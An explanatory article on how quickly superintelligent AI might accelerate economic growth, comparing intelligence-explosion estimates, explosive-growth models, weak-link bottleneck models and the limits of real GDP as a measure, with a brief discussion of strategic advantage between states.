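# How fast superintelligent AI could change the economy, and where strategic change could come sooner

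## What is meant by speed: output, physical production and power

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at practically all cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system, and economists, AI researchers and military analysts disagree widely about how it would affect production, incomes and international power. Predictions of its economic effect range from a few extra tenths of a percentage point of growth a year to an economy that doubles every year or faster. Some writers add that strategic change may come before economic change, since a state with such a system could gain a large edge over its rivals while its own economy changed little.

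Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. It means AI that can do practically all cognitive work about as well as a skilled human. Writers define both terms differently, which makes their forecasts hard to compare. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts AGI at the level of the median person. It defines superintelligence as AI that could beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do it perhaps ten times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets a higher standard for AGI, which must outperform at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Even superintelligence as the DeepMind report defines it would not be omnipotent, because physical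 and mathematical limits would still apply.

Speed here means the pace of change after superintelligent AI exists. When such AI will arrive is a separate question, and answering one settles little about the other. Someone could consistently expect superintelligence in 2028 followed by slow growth, or superintelligence in 2060 and an economy that doubles by 2062.

The two disputes overlap on the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of progress squeezed into months or less. AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Researchers summarize the balance between these two effects with a number,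 r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and slows if r is below 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, with no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

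"No other bottleneck" is a big assumption, because experiments need computing power, training needs data, some research tasks may resist automation, and a big training run can take three months or more. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automated AI research were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

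An intelligence explosion would produce a great deal of capable AI, but not necessarily a great deal of anything else. The same researchers, who take the prospect very seriously, allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators may need to be involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more bullish and expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They still expect mathematics and computational biology to advance much faster than drug development and high-energy particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Once invented, a technology still has to go through diffusion, the spread from first use to general use across firms, sectors and countries. Even a superintelligence would add very little to national output if its work were never used outside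 its data centre.

### Output, factories and the balance of power

People who ask how fast superintelligence would change the world may mean any of three quantities. The first is real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. The second is physical production, such as the output of steel, electricity, machines and robots. Writers who expect an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves, are mostly talking about physical production. The third is the balance of power between states, which can shift without anybody producing more because power is relative. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

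The atomic bomb is the clearest case of power shifting without a matching change in output or physical production. The Manhattan Project took about three years from launch to Hiroshima. (MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to illustrate a tenfold speed-up, which would fit the whole project into three months.) In August 1945 the United States had a weapon that no other state had. The bomb did not make American factories more productive, and it appeared in the national accounts only as part of government spending. American output soared during the war because of ships, aircraft and munitions, and would have done so without the bomb. Power could shift this quickly partly because the bomb needed only one user, whereas a technology that raises GDP needs millions, most of whom have to change how they work.

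World GDP growth can also change little during a strategic upheaval. In 2026 war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. According to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the International Monetary Fund estimated the net reduction in world growth at about 0.3 percentage points. It would have been 0.9 points if producers had not rerouted oil, run down stocks and pumped more elsewhere. Some Gulf states were hit much harder. The IMF expects Kuwait's economy to shrink by 16.7 percent and Iraq's by 16 percent, as reported in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

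### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to large differences in output within a working life. Output that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
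| 15 percent | about 5 years | 4 times | 33 times |
| 30 percent | about 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |
| 100 percent | 1 year | about 1,000 times | about 34 million times |

The world economy is currently growing at close to the rate in the second row. Business Standard reports that the IMF forecasts growth of 3.1 percent for the world and 2.3 percent for the United States in 2026. World growth was 3.5 percent in 2025.

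Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than today's, and writers usually set the threshold at 30 percent a year. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu define it this way. *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses their definition but disputes the prospect of such growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* uses the same figure and calls such growth wholly unprecedented, but finds it plausible by 2100.

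The 30 percent threshold for explosive growth is arbitrary. An economy growing at 15 percent a year would quadruple in a decade, yet a forecaster who expected that could truthfully deny expecting explosive growth. Small increases matter too. Raising annual growth from 2 percent to 2.3 percent, the sort of gain cautious economists have in mind, cuts the doubling time from 35 years to about 30.

How long a growth rate lasts also matters. One year of 30 percent growth, followed by a return to 3 percent, would leave the economy about a quarter larger than if it had grown at 3 percent throughout. That would be remarkable, but far less than the word "explosion" suggests. An economy would have to grow 30 percent a year for nearly nine years to reach ten times its starting size.

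### What real GDP leaves out

Statisticians can't directly add quantities of different goods and services, such as apples and haircuts, so they compute real growth as an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by that good's share of total spending. In symbols, g = Σ σᵢgᵢ, where σᵢ is the spending share of good i and gᵢ is the growth of its quantity. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to the total. Statisticians update the shares as they change from year to year.

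When the price of a good collapses, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it even while they use far more of it. Its weight in GDP then shrinks, and further gains in its production count for less and less. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of the *Canterbury Tales*. Anybody can now open it free of charge in as many browser windows as they like, so the supply of copies has in effect become infinite. This barely shows up in GDP, because readers spend their money on new books, which stay scarce while they are new.

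The fullest example in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) has only two goods. An economy at first produces only food, and the quantity grows 5 percent a year, so real GDP does too. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once performances are reasonably common, their number grows 1 percent a year. People can only enjoy so much of either good, and because food grows faster, an extra meal loses its value faster than an extra concert does. Spending therefore shifts towards music. Measured growth is 3 percent when half of spending goes on quartets and 1.4 percent when nine tenths does, and in the long run it falls to 1 percent.

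Nobody in this economy has lost anything, since they eat as much as they would have without the invention and have music as well. If the quartets then disappear, GDP falls further, and the country ends up with a lower GDP than a twin country that never had quartets, even though both have the same amount of food. GDP therefore depends on the path the economy took, which is strange for a measure of an economy's size.

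Keeping the price weights fixed would not solve the problem. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. An index that kept the old price of juice would show explosive growth, even though the only change would be free juice for people near a beach. Real GDP reliably tracks prosperity only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same proportions whether rich or poor. That condition fails because starving people spend a far larger share of their money on calories than billionaires do.

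This doesn't matter very much for most purposes. The Cato Institute's *GDP good actually* argues that real GDP per person is a good proxy for living standards because many of the things people need and care about have a price. Trammell agrees that GDP tracks prosperity well across countries at a given time, and within a country over both short and long periods. He objects to using it to compare possible futures with different technologies, which is the comparison a forecast about superintelligence has to make.

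New goods cause a further problem, which is older and easier to fix. A good has no price before it is invented, so statisticians have nothing to compare its first price with, and many digital goods never have a price. *Do real output and real wage measures capture reality* (Nordhaus, 1996) uses the history of lighting to argue that they do not. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) estimates the missing value of Facebook and smartphone cameras through choice experiments that give people a reason to answer honestly. Perfect experiments of this kind would solve the new-goods problem as economists usually state it, but not the string quartet problem.

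An alternative to GDP is to infer well-being from what people will pay to lower their risk of death, as Trammell and Jones (2026) do in *When GDP Misleads*. On their main calculation, the lifetime well-being of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by conventional methods. But if the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method shows a fall of more than half. The result depends too heavily on this one input for the measure to replace GDP yet.

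Steady growth figures may therefore hide a good deal of acceleration. In one of Trammell's models, the output of each good eventually rises to infinity at its own date, yet real GDP grows at a constant rate forever because spending has always moved on to newer goods by then. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, likewise explains the observed stability of growth by a constant number of new goods per unit of time, without requiring quantity, quality or variety to rise exponentially.

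Trammell still thinks growth some six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate is a natural central case if robots could produce everything, including more robots. He bases this on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and sees no reason why machines should be slower in the end. But he is very uncertain about the peak growth rate in such a world. His middle range runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times, with a one-in-four chance of less than ten. He also gives about one chance in three that a weak link, something the economy cannot do without and cannot make more of, permanently holds growth below ten times today's rate. His candidates include natural resources, aspects of governance and the human touch. Together, these estimates put his median peak at roughly ten times today's rate, the conventional threshold for explosive growth. He presents them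 as guesses.

He points out that measured growth could take off while people became worse off. If the bottleneck were something like natural beaches, a government could cause this by banning beach rentals, which would remove the bottleneck from GDP. He would therefore choose the measure to suit the question: energy use for how quickly humanity consumes its physical resources, something like the Trammell and Jones index for well-being, and, tentatively, real GDP for how fast the world seems to be changing. None of these would measure a shift in power between two states.

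Evidence on speed comes from growth models, engineering estimates, the history of earlier technologies, surveys and forecasts, current economic data, cyber tests and incidents, military cases, and models of rivalry between states. Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so modellers assume one, historians reason from weaker inventions, and testers measure today's systems and extrapolate. Even an actual superintelligence might be hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues point out that measuring general ability beyond the human level with any finite set of tests is an unsolved problem.

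## Growth models in which machines can do all work

The most dramatic predictions about growth come from ordinary economic theory. Economists model an economy as producing output from capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. The equations that describe two centuries of steady growth also predict very fast growth once machines can do every job. These jobs include physical work, so anyone who applies the models to superintelligence must also assume capable robots.

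### Why labour limits growth today

In the standard model, doubling both the machines and the workers doubles output. Doubling the machines alone does much less, because the same number of people have to run them all. In a common version, where labour has a weight of 70 percent and capital 30 percent, doubling the machines raises output by only 23 percent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, explains that when capital and labour complement each other, adding more capital eventually stops raising output per person. Rich countries have kept growing because better technology made each worker more productive.

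If a machine can do anything a worker can, labour is no longer the fixed factor, because a firm that is short of staff can buy more machines. In the accumulation feedback, the extra machines produce extra output, and part of that output buys still more machines. In the idea feedback, some of the machines do research, and the ideas they find make all the machines more productive, including the ones doing research.

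### The growth formula

The accumulation feedback on its own leads to a simple formula. An economy with output Y and a capital stock K invests a share s of its output each year, while wear and obsolescence destroy a share d of its capital. The capital stock therefore changes by sY − dK over the year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

g = s(Y/K) − d

If capital does all the work, doubling capital doubles output. The ratio of output to capital, Y/K, therefore stays constant, and both grow at the same rate g. Trammell and Korinek derive the same result without depreciation.

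| Share of output invested (s) | Yearly output per unit of capital (Y/K) | Depreciation (d) | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1/3 | 5 percent | 3.3 percent | 21 years |
| 50 percent | 1/3 | 5 percent | 11.7 percent | 6 years |
| 25 percent | 1 | 5 percent | 20 percent | 4 years |
| 50 percent | 1 | 5 percent | 45 percent | under 2 years |

The economy in the top row has no human workers, yet it grows barely faster than the world economy does now. Saving more can't fully make up for unproductive capital. With Y/K at one third, an economy that invested all its income would still grow at only 28 percent a year, short of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

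Automation alone is not enough for fast growth. Growth depends on how much a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year once machines also do the work people used to do. In rich countries today, a dollar's worth of capital produces roughly a third of a dollar of output a year, but with people running the machines. Without people, that figure could fall if the robots that replace them are expensive, or rise a lot if the robots are cheap.

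The formula also gives a constant growth rate, even if that rate is high. Growth keeps accelerating only if output per unit of capital (Y/K) keeps rising, and the idea feedback raises it.

### The first full cases for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving used the idea feedback to explain past growth as well as future growth. Growth in world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years, which Davidson attributes to people, capital and technology all being able to accumulate together. Richer societies fed more people, who had more ideas, which made societies richer. During the demographic transition, richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra people. AI that substitutes for labour would restore the feedback.

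Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. Their review is the other early full statement of the case for explosive growth. It sets out three drivers and tests them against nine objections.

Increasing returns are the driver closest to Davidson's argument. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AK^β, where A stands for technology and β is the percentage by which output rises when the capital stock rises by 1 percent. Spending on research raises A, but with diminishing effect. In the long run 1 percent more research raises A by λ/φ percent, where λ measures how well research effort scales and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. They take a value of about 0.32 for this ratio from a well-known study of the US economy. Growth accelerates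 if

λ/φ + β > 1

because 1 percent more capital then leads to more than 1 percent more output, which pays for more than 1 percent more capital. With λ/φ at 0.32, any β above 0.68 will do. If copying every factory and every machine worker doubles output, β is 1 and the economy clears the bar easily.

Their second argument needs no new ideas at all, only cheap digital workers. They divide one estimate of the computation done by a human brain, 10^15 operations a second, by what computer hardware delivered per dollar in 2023. The result is about $15,000 of hardware per human-equivalent worker. At that price, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows at 30 percent a year. In terms of the growth formula, each dollar of capital must be yielding about $1.50 of output a year, since 20 percent of 1.5 is 30 percent. (They leave depreciation out. If machines lost 30 percent of their value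 each year, the economy would have to invest 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have done.)

This result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a figure ten times higher. A digital worker would then need $150,000 of hardware, a dollar of capital would yield about 30 cents a year, and the economy would have to invest its entire output to grow at 30 percent. A tenfold uncertainty is not large for estimates of the brain, yet it accounts for most of the difference between an explosion and the top row of the table. They expect falling hardware prices to help, by a factor of ten to a hundred over 10 to 20 years. But their calculation leaves out the cost of robots and ignores that a rush to buy chips would raise their price. In 2023 they estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million such workers.

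The remaining driver is a one-off jump in output, which could happen even if people still had to do some of the work. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free. Everyone can then move to the other 10 percent, which puts ten times as many people on each remaining task. The size of the jump depends on f, the share of tasks left to people, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below one, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). With f at 10 percent and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, which would average more than 30 percent a year if it took less than about 17 years.

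Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments. It relies on an infinite supply of machine work on automated tasks. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They also have no good evidence for the share of tasks that would remain unautomated, and the jump might take many decades. Their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, comes from estimates for capital and labour in the United States, and individual tasks could be harder to swap for one another than those estimates suggest.

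### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss at length the objection that regulation will block explosive growth. They judge this "unlikely", though they think regulation may well delay such growth. Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or use intellectual property law to keep data from AI developers. Big data centres are hard to hide, which makes enforcement easier. But the gains from deployment would be enormous, the military stakes would discourage restraint, and better algorithms would keep lowering the computing power that a developer needs. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed proliferation without stopping it. They also cite England's bans meant to keep industrial machinery and skilled workers in the country, which smugglers defeated from the 1780s on and Parliament had repealed by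 the 1840s.

The objection that some inputs, such as land and energy, can't be increased quickly is harder to dismiss. They reply mostly that critics seldom say how tight the limit is. An economy may well run short of energy eventually, but that doesn't show it will run short before growth reaches 30 percent. This is a fair complaint, but the objection remains until somebody calculates the limit. They are more dismissive of the claim that consumers will insist on goods made by people, which they think may not fully account for an AI that can do everything a worker does.

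The review puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. The reasons it gives for not setting them higher include slow inputs, the severity of regulation, and doubts about the economic value of superhuman ability and the pace of automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called both this review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods. Later modellers have answered part of that criticism by adding frictions, separating the kinds of research and trying to measure the feedback loops. They have not agreed on what happens when a few essential tasks stay scarce.

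### A simulation with frictions

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, simulates how investment in chips and software leads to the automation of tasks, and then to output and further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth took off sooner than they expected. In the default version, growth could exceed 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. For growth to exceed 30 percent, AI had to be able to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

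The default version also predicted growth of 23 percent for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. So they added three frictions:

- AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and therefore invest less in research.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer.

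With all three frictions included, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. The frictions slowed the acceleration, but growth still became explosive around full automation.

The weight this deserves depends on what GATE still leaves out. It treats a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, although firms may need years to adopt the technology. It doesn't explicitly model robotics or market power. It also omits factors that would speed up growth, such as general technological progress and a rapid software-driven intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho add that the more growth-slowing factors a modeller includes, the more the result reflects the modeller's wishes.

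GATE conflicts most clearly with reality on investment. It implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Workers earn around $50 trillion a year worldwide, so in the model replacing them sooner is worth almost any upfront cost. Yet the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, which seemed vast at the time, was a fiftieth of that investment. Adding the first two frictions lowered the figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity or they know about obstacles that GATE leaves out. Potlogea and Ho can't say which, but they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. It could just as easily be evidence against the model. They conclude that near-certainty in either direction is unjustified.

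### Automated research and the 13 percent threshold

GATE treats AI research as one activity among many. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models an economy in which progress in each research sector speeds up progress in others. Better algorithms make AI workers more effective at designing chips, and better chips let the economy run more AI workers, who improve algorithms. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

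The test works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The modellers ask how much faster each kind of input accumulates when there is 1 percent more of each of the others, and combine the answers into one number. If that number is above one, each round of improvement produces a bigger next round. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has also guessed how likely it is that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Its *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50 percent chance for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips.

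In the combined model, explosive growth requires surprisingly little automation. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at 13 percent of tasks, if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because diminishing returns have slowed progress far less in computer hardware than elsewhere.

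The 13 percent figure rests on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that each task keeps a constant share of total costs. If AI takes over tasks that make up 13 percent of costs, doing a hundred times as much work on them raises output by about 80 percent, and a million times as much raises it sixfold, even if the amount of other work stays the same. Extra work on the automated tasks never stops raising output, which is hard to believe of most real production. A hospital with a million times as much record-keeping and the same number of nurses, for example, would not treat six times as many patients.

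Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if people remain a bottleneck, extra AI workers add less and less, and growth trails off, as the economists Jones and Tonetti argue. They reply that AI may take over new tasks quickly enough to keep the bottleneck from slowing growth. That is possible, but their claim then requires the economy to keep automating rapidly, not just to cross the 13 percent threshold once.

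A model economy just above the threshold might still take many decades to explode. In the scenario that has attracted more attention, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and within six years output reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output. Nobody expects infinite output, so the sensible reading is that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

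Even mathematically, the singularity depends on strict conditions. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can be faster than exponential for ever without reaching infinity on any date. For a true singularity, each round of the feedback loop has to get shorter, with its length shrinking rapidly towards zero, and long training runs are an obstacle to this. If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, no singularity occurs, however large the improvements.

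The number of AI researchers may also be a poor guide to how much research gets done. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that standard models assume every doubling of researchers gives the same proportional boost, however many there already are, even though more researchers speed up the work only if they can split it into useful pieces and combine the results. The author still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly objects that the usual model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. It therefore separates how many research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them.

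### How strong the loops are now

In September 2026 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Basil Halperin worked on both this paper and the one behind the 13 percent threshold, so the two do not represent rival camps. The question is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Acceleration sustains itself if

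return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

They can estimate two of the three terms. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year. The inputs to research have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the term is about 6.5 in their units.

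The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is the gap between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To see how close the industry is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent and studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude models have since gained 16 points, and in a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. That works out to 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is also very likely too high, since it is the staff's own estimate.

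Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but different estimates could easily overturn it. The 9 percent gain they calculate is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the recent gain would be 19 percent a point. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is also an older estimate, and a newer one they cite is tenfold a year. In the same formula, that would cut the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent average. Other evidence supports their conclusion. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

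A shortage of computing power could weaken the loop as it speeds up, partly because many improved algorithms help only in larger training runs. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which AI earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower, but it would add to the total.

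They also separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, and improving algorithms is largely that kind of work. The software loop could therefore become self-sustaining and produce AI that is extraordinarily good at making better AI without economic output accelerating, because work whose results are slower or harder to check could keep improving at roughly its old pace.

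## Growth models in which some tasks stay scarce

If a superintelligence had no capable robots, people would still have to lay bricks, wire houses and bathe patients. How much the superintelligence could raise output depends on how much the economy needs this work. The work is a weak link if it limits total output however cheap other tasks become. A builder who gets unlimited free architectural drawings but no extra bricklayers will not finish many more houses.

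How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, written e here. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, the economy uses about e percent more of it relative to the other. When e is below one, the relative quantity rises by less than the relative price falls, so the cheaper task takes a shrinking share of spending, and no amount of it can fully replace the other. The 13 percent threshold of Davidson and colleagues assumes the Cobb-Douglas case, in which e equals one.

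### What free cognitive work would add

Suppose a group of tasks makes up a share x of all costs, AI makes those tasks free and unlimited, and every other input stays the same. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that output then rises by the factor

(1 − x)^(e/(e − 1))

At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x) if tasks that make up a share x of costs become free. Similarly, a driver who spends 60 percent of a trip's time on the motorway and 40 percent in town could make at most 2.5 trips in the time one used to take, even at infinite speed on the motorway. Free cognitive work with a 60 percent share of costs would likewise multiply output by 2.5. Making software free, which accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, would raise output once, by about 2 percent.

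| Elasticity (e) | Free software (x = 2 percent) | Free tasks worth a third of GDP | Free tasks worth 60 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5 percent | +11 percent | +26 percent |
| 0.3 | +0.9 percent | +19 percent | +48 percent |
| 0.5 | +2 percent | +50 percent | 2.5 times |
| 0.75 | +6 percent | 3.4 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | +20 percent | 38 times | about 3,800 times |

The gain becomes infinite when e reaches one. Different assumptions about this one parameter can therefore account for most of the disagreement between this section's economists and the last section's.

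The 60 percent share is generous, because it is about what all labour earns in the United States, including physical work. Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP for cognitive work, assuming that half of all pay goes to jobs someone could do remotely with a computer. In a calculation by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI accounts for half of all inputs and GDP still rises by only 19 percent, which matches the formula at an elasticity of 0.2.

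Jones and Tonetti set e at 0.3. As evidence for this low value, they cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, and more recent studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for individual tasks, because the figures for capital and labour include the flexibility firms gain by automating more tasks. They also point to computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one predicts this decline, because use grows more slowly than prices fall.

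This is decent evidence about the past. But the formula takes the price of cognitive work to zero, far outside the range of any of those studies, and firms facing such prices would have strong reason to redesign production around the scarce tasks. Our builder might switch to factory-made houses that need hardly any bricklayers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more generally that the deep parameters of such models may not stay constant once AI changes how people work and do research.

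The formula also holds every other input fixed. With 90 percent of tasks free and an elasticity of 0.5, it gives a tenfold gain. Erdil and Besiroglu got a hundredfold gain from the same numbers because they let all workers move into the remaining 10 percent of tasks. An accountant who retrains as a bricklayer adds labor to those scarce tasks, but probably not in the first year.

Even a one-off gain can look like fast growth while it is happening. A 2.5-fold increase adds more than 9 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread over ten years, and about 3 if it is spread over thirty.

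### How automation has raised productivity since 1950

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of past growth came from automation so they could project the process forward. They focus on growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra machines and workers do not explain.

In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have improved much. This gives a simple accounting rule:

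TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital earned about 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and that baseline growth was about zero. They give the example of inverting matrices without a computer, at which a college graduate today is probably not much better than a graduate in 1950 was.

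They also calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared if firms had kept improving their machines but automated no more tasks after 1950. The tasks people still do are weak links that limit how much better machines can raise output, so an economy grows by automating more of those tasks.

The accounting depends on how many tasks firms automated, but no statistical agency collects that figure. Jones and Tonetti instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had it list around a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it to judge what fraction of each task machines did in various years. By its estimates, the automated share in private business was 33 percent in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining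 human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti rightly call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their central finding about machines, an estimated advantage over people in private business, falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how stable the answers are. The estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the machine advantage at 5 points or more, while the March version put it at 3 or more across sectors.

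Another assumption is that firms tend to automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. It rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, like chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption seems plausible, but nobody has tested it on this kind of data.

### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti model an economy that produces ideas as well as goods, with the same automated tasks helping to produce both. Ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the richer economy pays for more research. They run this feedback loop at two speeds.

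In the slower simulation, machines everywhere improve at the historical rate for private business. Growth rises from 2 percent to just 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results look the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always have to do a few percent of them.

In the faster simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the machine advantage was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, a singularity like the one in Davidson and colleagues' model. If people must always do some essential tasks, this singularity never happens, and growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at half a percent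 a year, based on introspection.

The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, nearly double what the IMF expects for the United States in 2026, so its economy already differs from the real one. The slower simulation's finding that growth stays tame is not robust in the long run. Growth eventually explodes if the overall strength of the flywheel exceeds 1, and private business comes out at 0.95. But with an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and everything else unchanged, Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for calculating that strength gives about 1.3. The explosion might still be very far off, and the simulation's slow path over the next few decades is better supported.

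Critics mostly dispute the assumed speed of automation. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The fastest scenario in the version of the paper he discusses reaches 13 percent. He thinks the growth forecasts differ almost entirely because of the disagreement about robots, and that the model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions.

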